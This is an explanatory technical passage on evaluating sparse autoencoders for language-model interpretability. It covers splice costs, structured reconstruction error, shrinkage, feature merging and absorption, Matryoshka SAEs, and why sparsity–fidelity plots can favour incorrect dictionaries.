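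Setting the residual stream to zero wrecks the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 12.0 with zeros but only to 3.1 with the reconstruction, the loss recovered is 8.9/9.0, or 98.9 per cent, even though perplexity has gone up by 10.5 per cent. A reconstruction with a loss of 3.9 would still recover 90 per cent, but it would multiply perplexity by about two and a half.

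In 2024 Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding measure, the amount of pretraining compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced one. When they spliced their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss by the usual formula, but the resulting loss was that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Both figures can be right because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, for example, a tenfold cut in compute would raise it by only 12 per cent. A small rise in loss can therefore correspond to a large cut in compute, though two models with the same average loss may make different mistakes.

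### Splice costs in nine models

Delisle and Tan published splice costs for nine models in November 2026. They used TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, trained on a middle layer of each model. The dictionaries were small, with only four times as many latents as the activation has entries, and each result comes from a single training run. In the table, the rise in perplexity follows from the splice cost. The last two columns give the variance unexplained with and without the dominant direction that massive activations create.

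| Model | Original loss (nats) | Splice cost (nats) | Rise in perplexity | FVU, all directions | FVU outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 19.2% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 17.3% | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 11.4% | 0.9% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 26.9% | 1.3% | 28.4% |
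| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 12.2% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 9.3% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8.4% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The increase in loss from splicing is more serious in some models than in others. After splicing at a single layer, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the untouched Pythia-1.4B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, keeps about two thirds of its advantage over Gemma-2-2B. Larger dictionaries would probably make the increase smaller, so the table represents small SAEs rather than the best ones available. Removing the dominant direction before training also reduces the increase, by 44 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 11 per cent or less in the other models.

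The table also shows that explained variance is a poor predictor of splice cost across models. Gemma-2-9B has the highest FVU over all directions but the lowest splice cost. Leaving out the dominant direction does not fix this, because Pythia-70M then has the lowest FVU of the nine models but the second-highest splice cost.

Within one model, squared error and splice cost agree much better. Gao and colleagues found that splice cost follows a clean power law in squared error when L0 is fixed and only dictionary size changes. The relationship varies with the type of SAE. On GPT-2, TopK SAEs had a lower splice cost than other types with the same squared error. The relationship can also break down when researchers change the number of active latents after training. Squared error is therefore a reasonable guide for comparing similar SAEs on the same layer, but unreliable otherwise.

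### Replacing several layers at once

A single splice leaves the rest of the model intact, but describing the model's whole computation in terms of latents requires replacing many layers, and the loss then rises quickly. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports this for Llama-3.1-8B, using published SAEs with 131,072 latents, of which 50 are active per token. With SAEs at layers 10, 20 and 30, the model's loss was 3.55 nats. With seven SAEs, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, it was 7.83, a perplexity of about 2,500. With five SAEs, at layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, it was almost 10, which is worse than predicting every token from its overall frequency and ignoring the context. Since five SAEs did more damage than seven, the choice of layers evidently matters as well as their number.

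One reason for the steep rise is that each replacement adds an error, which propagates to the later layers (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*). The second SAE in the chain has to encode an activation that the first has already distorted, and it was not trained on such activations. To avoid this, researchers who trace computations through several layers of latents have usually kept the reconstruction errors in the model as extra terms.

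Chen and colleagues instead left the SAEs alone and fine-tuned the language model around them, adding a small number of trainable weights to bring its output with the SAEs in place closer to its original output. The loss with three SAEs fell from 3.55 to 2.45, lower than the loss with only one SAE and no fine-tuning. With seven, it fell from 7.83 to 2.78. This is a large improvement, but it comes from changing the model. The added weights sit in layers before the SAEs as well as after them, so the latents now describe the activations of a slightly different network. A low loss obtained this way helps anyone who wants a model that works well with SAEs, but it is weaker evidence that the SAEs had captured what the original model uses.

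### Are the errors worse than random ones?

The damage from splicing in a reconstruction is easier to judge when compared with the damage from a random error of the same size. In March 2024 the researcher Wes Gurnee ran this comparison on GPT-2, using 2 million tokens of text. For each activation, Gurnee measured the distance to its reconstruction, then spliced in a random point at the same distance from the activation instead. At every layer, the SAE's reconstructions did 2 to 4.5 times as much damage as the random points, measured by either KL divergence or loss.

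Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty tend to produce reconstructions that are too short, but this did not account for the gap. Neither did errors building up over many tokens, because the gap remained when only one token's activation was replaced. The gap was much smaller for SAEs trained on the output of attention modules, where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing squared error further might therefore not make reconstructions more faithful to the model.

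Whether this follows depends on the random points. For a small error $e$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac12\, e^\top F\, e$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. Squared error would be a perfect substitute only if all directions were equally sensitive. Suppose that GPT-2's predictions depended equally on 100 of the 768 dimensions at some layer and not at all on the rest. A random error would have on average only 13 per cent of its squared length in the dimensions that matter. An error made up entirely of directions the model uses would do nearly eight times as much damage at the same length. SAE errors could look bad simply because random noise is mostly harmless.

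In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that GPT-2 tolerates random noise well. In one example, they rotated a real activation in random directions while keeping its length, and the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations had no such plateau. The predictions also changed sooner when they moved a real activation towards another real activation than when they moved it towards a random one with the same mean and covariance as real activations. This suggested that a fair comparison for SAE errors should use directions in which real activations differ.

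*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in the second experiment. Moving an activation $x$ towards another activation $y$ means stepping along $y - x$, which partly erases $x$. This erasure had a large effect of its own, and Heimersheim later added a note to the first study expressing less confidence in its result. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two *other* activations, $y_1 - y_2$. If activations are sums of feature directions, this difference is also a mixture of feature directions, but it has no $x$ term. The results were similar whether they took $y_1$ and $y_2$ from real text or from a normal distribution with the same covariance.

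They then repeated Gurnee's comparison. SAE reconstructions again did much more damage than evenly spread random noise. But at layer 6, the new baselines did about as much damage as the SAEs, almost regardless of the SAEs' L0. At other layers, the new baselines generally came closer to the SAEs than random noise did, but how close varied considerably by layer, and nobody has explained why.

The original measurements hold up, but the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful mostly does not, at least for GPT-2. Even so, the SAE's errors at layer 6 do about as much damage as a mixture of feature directions of the same length. They would do less if the SAE captured the features and left out only noise that the model ignores. What the SAE leaves out therefore seems to matter about as much, for its size, as an ordinary difference between activations.

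SAEs also seem to miss something about how latents combine. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding up latents' directions. Matching the statistics and geometry of the latents in real activations made the artificial ones behave more like real ones, but they still had no plateaus around them. Real activations evidently have further structure that the later layers respond to and that a list of latents with plausible strengths does not reproduce.

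### Two parts of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked inside the error itself. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and about 247,000 activations. For each SAE they fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation, then tested it on activations left out of the fit. This splits the error into two parts:

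$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

When a dictionary lacks a feature, the resulting error is normally a linear function of the activation. If the missing direction $f_2$ is perpendicular to all the others, the error is $a_2 f_2$, which the matrix $f_2 f_2^\top$ computes from the activation. If the dictionary contains $f_2$ but its latent stays off whenever $a_2$ is below some threshold, the error is $a_2 f_2$ below the threshold and zero above it. No matrix can compute that error from the activation.

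$B$ predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. The error's length was easier to predict. A linear function of the activation accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length in most layers, and less in the first and last few. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. The linearly predictable part of the error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so it was not just a correction for reconstructions that are too short, which would point in nearly the same direction as the activation.

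In the middle layers of the Gemma models, at a fixed L0, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, as we would expect if larger dictionaries pick up missing features. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in those layers, even though the number of latents varied by more than a factor of ten, and fell a little in some others.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error might consist of undiscovered features. They took a single Gemma-2-9B SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. These differences are consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer missing features, though they are not large.

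Nonlinear error would matter little if it didn't affect the model's output. To test this, the researchers added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction separately and spliced each sum into layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each part reduced the increase in loss from splicing roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have done slightly better. The nonlinear part therefore carries about as much useful information for its size as the linear part, even though only the linear part shrinks with a bigger dictionary.

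A weak encoder doesn't seem to cause the nonlinear error. When the researchers kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with an iterative search for a better code, total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. SAEs trained on the components that feed into the layer helped a little more. Their reconstructions predicted 4 to 14 per cent of the variance of the nonlinear error.

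### The error that more latents do not remove

The constant nonlinear error may help to explain a puzzle in the earlier results on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the FVU of a TopK SAE with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The first term falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain $n$, so adding latents cannot reduce it. With the fitted values $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$, the second term is 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.18 for 128. If the formula holds for dictionaries of any size, even an infinitely large one would leave 18 per cent of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 128.

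This is an extrapolation, so its exact value is uncertain. A separate fit of FVU against training compute has a constant of only 0.09. But including a constant substantially improved both fits, which Gao and colleagues had not expected. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise that has no sparse description. Pure noise would be harmless if the model ignored it. The splicing results of Engels and colleagues make harmless noise a less likely explanation, if the constant term and the nonlinear error are largely the same thing. The two may not be entirely the same, because Engels and colleagues' extrapolation for Gemma-2-9B levels off above the nonlinear error, leaving some linear error however large the dictionary becomes.

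### From a low splice cost to real features

Suppose that future SAEs overcome all this and reach a splice cost of zero. Would their latents then be the model's real features? A simple construction shows that the cost alone cannot settle this. Take any rotation of the activation space, that is, a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top = I$, and use its columns as the dictionary. The code is $Q^\top x$ and the reconstruction is

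$$\hat{x} = QQ^\top x = x$$

If the dictionary is a rotation matrix, the reconstruction is exact, so putting it back into the model leaves the loss unchanged for every text, at every layer of every model. An SAE that allows only positive strengths can do the same with two latents per column, one for each sign. Infinitely many rotations get this perfect score, and a randomly chosen one is unrelated to how the model works.

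The rotation's code is not sparse. In Gemma-2-2B it would have about 2,304 active latents per token, where a typical SAE has 100 or so. Requiring sparsity excludes the rotation, but a low splice cost would still not be enough to show that the latents are the model's real features. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely large dictionary whose directions fill the space so densely that a single latent can rebuild any activation. It would have one active latent per token and no splice cost, but it would only be a list of possible activations. A low splice cost is therefore informative only together with a low L0 and a dictionary of limited size.

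Good reconstruction does not guarantee that training has settled on particular directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared dictionaries from different training runs and found that, with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the directions in different runs are barely more similar than those of random dictionaries. If two runs reconstruct activations equally well with different directions, we cannot use reconstruction to tell which run, if either, has found the model's own directions.

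A large drop in the model's performance when the reconstruction is put back in is much easier to interpret than a small one. A large drop shows that the later layers were using something the SAE failed to pass on, or that the SAE added something harmful. A small drop shows that the reconstruction still contains the information the model needs, but not that the SAE divides up that information the way the model does.

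Testing latents one at a time comes closer to showing whether they are real features. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along the directions of individual latents that were not active in the text. This changed the predictions more than pushing them in random directions, so the latents would beat a random rotation on this test. Latents from sparser SAEs had larger effects. But pushing along the difference between two activations had more effect than some SAEs' latents and less than others'. Such a difference mixes many features, so a large effect on the predictions does not show that a direction is a single feature.

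Gao and colleagues ran a stricter test on GPT-2 that combined splicing with interpretability. They described each latent by the short token patterns that activate it, used these descriptions to predict how strongly it would activate on new text, and spliced in a reconstruction built from the predictions. In the best case, the model still did better than one that predicts each token only from the token before it, but it lost most of what the original reconstruction had preserved. The descriptions therefore missed most of the useful information that the SAE had passed on to the model. Token patterns are a crude way to describe a latent, and better descriptions would presumably preserve more.

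## What the sparsity term rewards

Requiring a low L0 excludes useless dictionaries such as a random rotation. Of the rest, the sparsity term favours those that use the fewest or weakest latents, which may not match the model. The sparsest accurate code can understate how strong a feature is, merge features that occur together, or leave a general feature unmarked wherever a more specific one is present. Newer designs have largely fixed the first problem. The other two are harder to remove because any reward for sparsity encourages them.

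### Shrinkage

Suppose a feature is present with strength $a$, and the SAE has a latent that points exactly along its direction. If the latent fires with strength $z$, the loss with an L1 penalty is

$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Its derivative, $-2(a-z)+\lambda$, is zero at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The best code therefore understates each feature it keeps by $\lambda/2$ and drops any feature weaker than that. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 5 becomes 4.5, a strength of 2 becomes 1.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes zero. Understating the two stronger features does not make the code any sparser, because their latents are on either way.

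*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives this constant loss of strength and notes that it eliminates weak features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that once every reconstruction lies within $\lambda/2$ of its activation, no additional latent can lower the loss. Anything the model encodes on a smaller scale than that can therefore stay missing, however large the dictionary is.

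Adding $\lambda/2$ back to every active latent looks like an easy repair. But the penalty can also distort the directions that an SAE learns, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that rescaling the strengths afterwards was not enough. They noticed that the encoder does two jobs, deciding which latents are on and estimating how strong they are, and that only the first needs a sparsity penalty. Their Gated SAE separates the two:

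$$z = \mathbf{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{gate}}>0\big]\odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The first factor is 1 for latents that are on and 0 for the rest. The second gives each latent's strength, with ReLU replacing negative values by zero. An on–off switch provides no useful gradient for training, so the L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the value inside the brackets. An extra loss term keeps this value informative by requiring a copy of the decoder to reconstruct the activation from it. Both factors use the same encoder directions, apart from a rescaling, so the design adds few parameters, but each training step takes about 50 per cent more computation.

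Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a ratio that is 1 for unbiased reconstructions and lower for reconstructions that are too short. Gated SAEs scored close to 1, while ordinary SAEs scored lower and became more biased as the sparsity penalty increased. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for similar fidelity. In a blind rating of 342 latents, people found the Gated ones only slightly more interpretable, and the difference was not statistically significant. Correcting the latents' strengths therefore improved the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity much more than it improved interpretability.

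JumpReLU and TopK avoid shrinkage more directly. JumpReLU adds a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, so the loss is $(a-z)^2+\lambda$ when the latent is on, which is lowest at $z=a$. If the latent is off, the loss is $a^2$, so features weaker than $\sqrt{\lambda}$ still disappear, but the others keep their full strength. TopK has no penalty, so nothing reduces the strengths, and weak features are lost only when they aren't among the top $k$. These designs and their variants have since become standard, and shrinkage is now mainly a concern for older SAEs and for methods that reintroduce the L1 penalty.

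### Merged features

Imagine tokens that describe coloured shapes. On each of them, the model adds one direction for the colour, red or blue, and one for the shape, circle or triangle. The four directions are perpendicular and the strengths are always 1. A dictionary of four latents can reconstruct these activations perfectly in two ways (ignoring the decoder's constant term):

| Latents | L0 | L1 penalty, in units of $\lambda$ | Squared error |
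|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, circle, triangle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red circle, red triangle, blue circle, blue triangle | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A combined direction of length one has to fire at $\sqrt2$ to supply both parts. Every kind of sparsity term favours the second dictionary, even though none of its latents matches any of the model's four features. This problem is called feature composition.

Two colours and two shapes are a special case, because there are as many combinations as separate features. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 20 latents for the separate features or 100 for the combinations. Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that training can favour combinations even when they use up latents that other features need. In Till's example, the model has two common features that often occur together and a third that is rare, and the SAE has three latents.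 The SAE can use one latent for each feature, or it can use one for each common feature when it occurs alone and one for the pair, leaving none for the rare feature.

For example, suppose all strengths are 1, the common features occur together on 5 per cent of tokens, the rare one occurs on 0.5 per cent, and each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss. A latent for the pair replaces two active latents with one on those 5 per cent of tokens, which lowers the average loss by 0.005. Omitting the rare feature adds a squared error of 1 on 0.5 per cent of tokens but removes the 0.1 penalty there, which raises the average loss by 0.0045. The dictionary that merges two features and misses the third therefore has the lower loss.

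The argument is weaker if the strengths vary independently. A latent for "red triangle" has a fixed direction, so it can only supply red and triangle in a fixed proportion. If their strengths are $a$ and $b$, with equal averages, the best single latent leaves an average squared error of

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-b)^2\big] = \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each strength. Merging saves one charge of $\lambda$, so it lowers the loss only if $\sigma^2 < \lambda$. Strengths spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 have a variance of 0.083, so a charge of 0.1 would still favour the merged latent. If they range from 0 to 2, the variance is 0.33 and separate latents win. Till adds that an SAE with latents to spare could learn several versions of the pair, each with a different proportion.

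Dorrell's analysis gives some further grounds for optimism. It derives a condition that the latents of any optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy, and separate features satisfy it if each still covers its full range while the others are off. But meeting this condition only rules out improvements from small changes to the dictionary. Dorrell also shows that when two latents together reconstruct an activation, a spare latent in the direction of that activation could reconstruct it with a lower L1 penalty. Training could therefore plausibly settle on independent features, but with enough latents they are not the best possible solution.

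In real SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as mathematical prose or physics writing. They thought the model itself might contain even finer features of this kind. Till suspects instead that the model has one feature for "the" and others for the subject, and that the SAE merged them. To test this, Till proposed penalising latents that point in similar directions. If the model's features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should reduce accuracy only slightly. In a commenter's quick trial on a one-layer model, the penalty lowered the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0. This fits Till's explanation, but the trial is too limited to show which explanation is right.

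*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, which trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". But it also has a sparsity term, so these parts may be merged features too.

### Absorption

If one feature implies another, the sparsest code leaves a gap in the more general one. Take a parent feature, such as "starts with S", that is present on 10 per cent of tokens, and a child, such as the word "short", that is present on 2 per cent and always together with the parent. Their directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular, and both strengths are 1. Two latents can represent them in either of these ways:

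| Tokens | Share | Honest code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 8% | parent latent, $f_1$ | parent latent, $f_1$ |
| Parent and child | 2% | parent latent, $f_1$, and child latent, $f_2$ | child latent only, $f_1+f_2$ |
| Average L0 | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both codes reconstruct every activation perfectly. In the absorbed code, the child latent's direction includes the parent's, so the parent latent can stay off when both features are present. The parent latent's encoder computes $f_1-f_2$, which is 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when both are present. The parent latent never fires wrongly, but it misses every child token, and these make up a fifth of the cases in which it should fire.

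Chanin and colleagues proved that an L1 penalty leads training towards the absorbed code step by step. Let the child latent contain a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction. The parent latent then only has to supply $1-\delta$ on child tokens, and the average penalty (divided by $\lambda$) is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone. In our example, this falls steadily from 0.12 at $\delta=0$ to 0.10 at $\delta=1$. The proof lets the child's direction grow longer as it takes in the parent's. If we fix its length at one, the penalty ends at 0.108 instead, but it still falls all the way.

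They also trained small SAEs on synthetic data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent but still recovered the two unrelated features. A BatchTopK SAE trained on similar data also absorbed the parent, even without an L1 penalty, because absorption frees an active latent for use elsewhere.

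Less regular data produced partial absorption. When the parent's strength varied, the parent latent often fired weakly on child tokens, at 0.22 in one case where the correct value was 1. When the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on tokens with both features. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that whether absorption happens depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty when the child sometimes occurs without the parent.

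Dorrell's optimality condition generalizes this result. A parent and child cannot both have their own latents in an optimal L1 dictionary, whatever the angle between their directions. Absorption turns them into mutually exclusive categories, which can each have a latent. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a published SAE for GPT-2 and found none that violated the condition on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did violate it on code and on French or German text. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a certain grammatical latent did. Because training would remove pairs in which one latent fires only when the other does, their absence from a dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks such hierarchies.

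### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using a task with known answers: naming a word's first letter. They gave the model a few example words with their first letters, followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations at the new word's token, then looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

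In one SAE, a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so added a similar amount of the S direction. Removing this latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other, but removing only the part of it outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. This is good causal evidence that the model was using the S information and that the latent for "short" had absorbed it.

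They then defined an absorption rate, which is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens whose letter the probe gets right. A token counts as absorbed if the probe gets its letter right, all the main latents for that letter are off, and one other latent partly aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher for larger and sparser dictionaries.

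This measure is conservative because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter to another token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses a broader version that includes these cases and works at every layer. By this broader measure, a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 had an absorption rate of 0.49 on Gemma-2-2B.

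First letters may be an extreme case, since every word that starts with S is a possible child, but the problem also occurs outside spelling. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

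### Nested dictionaries as a remedy

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to prevent absorption. It orders its latents and adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. (A further term, which revives unused latents, is left out here.) In the parent–child example, let the inner dictionary contain only the parent latent. With the absorbed code, this latent is off on child tokens, so the inner reconstruction misses both directions and has a squared error of 2. With the honest code, the error is 1. Absorption therefore saves 0.02 active latents per token but adds 0.02 to the average inner error, and it no longer pays if an active latent costs less than 1.

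On first letters in Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three. Its latents also overlapped less in direction, which suggests fewer merged features. However, it explained 70 per cent of the variance rather than 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures, although they looked slightly worse than their competitors on the usual comparison of sparsity and fidelity.

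The inner dictionaries also distort features, because with few latents they can reduce squared error by mixing child features into parent latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. With the frequencies above, an inner latent that points exactly along the parent leaves an average error of 0.020. Tilting it 13 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.015 and makes the child's share of its direction 0.24 times the parent's. When Chanin et al. trained a single-latent SAE on data with the same proportions, this ratio was about a quarter. Hedging comes from squared error and is worse in narrower dictionaries, whereas absorption comes from sparsity and is worse in wider ones.

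The two effects push a parent's encoder in opposite directions, so they can partly cancel. Giving each inner dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one kept absorption low and improved probing and some other scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. Heavier inner weights did better on one measure of how well latents isolate a concept, and the researchers could not explain why. They don't expect any single set of weights to suit every feature.

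Matryoshka SAEs still absorb features when they are very sparse. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce this by replacing 30 per cent of the text's tokens with an ellipsis during SAE training, so that features occur together less regularly. At an L0 of 20, the score for Gemma-2-2B rose from 90.8 to 94.6, where higher means less absorption. At an L0 of 80 or 160, scores were already near 99 and fell slightly. The gains may be modest partly because masking other words cannot break a strict implication, such as "short" starting with S. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't ensure that the same latents recur when training is repeated.

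### Can absorbed latents still be useful descriptions?

An absorbed code loses no information. In the example, the parent is present exactly when either latent fires, and comparing the two directions shows that the child latent also supplies the parent. The "short" latent in Gemma carried the information that the model used to name the first letter, so an accurate description of it would be "the word 'short', including its first letter", not just "the word 'short'".

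Even Chanin and colleagues, in the first-letter study, do not treat every departure from one latent per concept as a failure. One SAE had separate latents for capital and lower-case L, and they note that this may be more useful than a single latent, depending on the purpose. They also suggest using absorption to discover hierarchies, since an absorbed parent latent has an encoder that keeps it from firing on the child, while the child's decoder direction contains the parent. Other things can also cause this asymmetry, so it would need checking.

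The defence is stronger for reconstruction than for detection. Someone who wants to know whether a model is representing deception needs a latent that fires in every case, and the gaps are hard to notice when looking only at the texts on which it fires most strongly. Editing also becomes unreliable. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's first letter and switched on the one for another letter, the edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others, as we would expect if different latents carried the letter in different words. To recover the parent, one would have to find every child that has absorbed it. This is easy with two latents, but a first letter could have hundreds of children.

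## Comparing dictionaries by sparsity and fidelity

Researchers usually justify a new kind of SAE with a plot of how well it reconstructs activations at each level of sparsity, measured by L0, the average number of latents active per input. In synthetic data with known features, if L0 is too low, a wrong dictionary reconstructs the activations better than the correct one. Researchers therefore can't treat L0 as a free choice, because setting it too low can make the latents point in the wrong directions as well as reduce accuracy.

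### The sparsity–fidelity frontier

To plot sparsity against fidelity, researchers train the same kind of SAE several times on the same layer, with the same dictionary size but different sparsity settings. Each SAE gives one point, with its L0 on one axis and its squared error, explained variance or loss recovered on the other. The curve through the best points is the method's sparsity–fidelity frontier. One method dominates another if it reconstructs better at every L0, so neither dominates if their curves cross.

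The frontier became the main yardstick partly because nothing better was available. L0 and reconstruction error can be measured without knowing the model's real features, and SAE training already optimises them. Karvonen and colleagues observe that this trade-off guided most improvements on the original L1 design. Papers on new architectures typically present the frontier as their main result, while their interpretability scores are often inconclusive. For example, the finding that Gated SAEs need about half as many active latents as ordinary ones comes from comparing two frontiers.

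### A plot that rejects the correct dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this way of comparing dictionaries on activations built from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature was present about a third of the time and the rarest 5% of the time, and the features had random positive and negative correlations with each other. On average, 11 features were present at once, which they call the true L0. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents and built another SAE by hand from the 50 true feature directions.

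With an L0 of 11, training recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the hand-built SAE, which contains the true features. The hand-built SAE has to leave out about six of the features present, and each omission adds roughly 0.8 to the error. The trained SAE avoids some of this error with latents that each mix several correlated features. It had lower error than the hand-built SAE at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents bore almost no resemblance to the true features, so choosing between the two by sparsity and reconstruction error would mean discarding the correct dictionary.

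### Why mixing lowers the error

Two features are enough to show the effect. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular and have strength 1. Each occurs alone on 15 per cent of tokens, and they occur together on 10 per cent. A TopK SAE has two latents but may use only one per token. If the latents point along $f_1$ and $f_2$, the SAE reconstructs every token perfectly except those with both features, where it misses one. The average squared error is therefore 0.10.

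Now tilt the first latent towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$, and let it fire at the strength that reconstructs each activation best. The average error becomes

$$0.15\,\sin^2\theta + 0.10\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error the tilt adds when $f_1$ is present alone, and the second is the error that remains when both features are present. For a small tilt, the first term rises by an amount proportional to $\theta^2$ and the second falls by an amount proportional to $\theta$, so some tilt always reduces the total error. The best angle is about 27 degrees, which halves the total error to 0.05.

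Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for any number of perpendicular features. Suppose that latent $i$ sometimes fires while feature $j$ is present but its own latent misses the cut. Tilting latent $i$ towards $f_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ then changes the expected error at the rate

$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

where $A$ is that event and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The rate is negative, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. Training would move away from it even if it started there. This matches an experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, in which the researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. It drifted into mixed latents.

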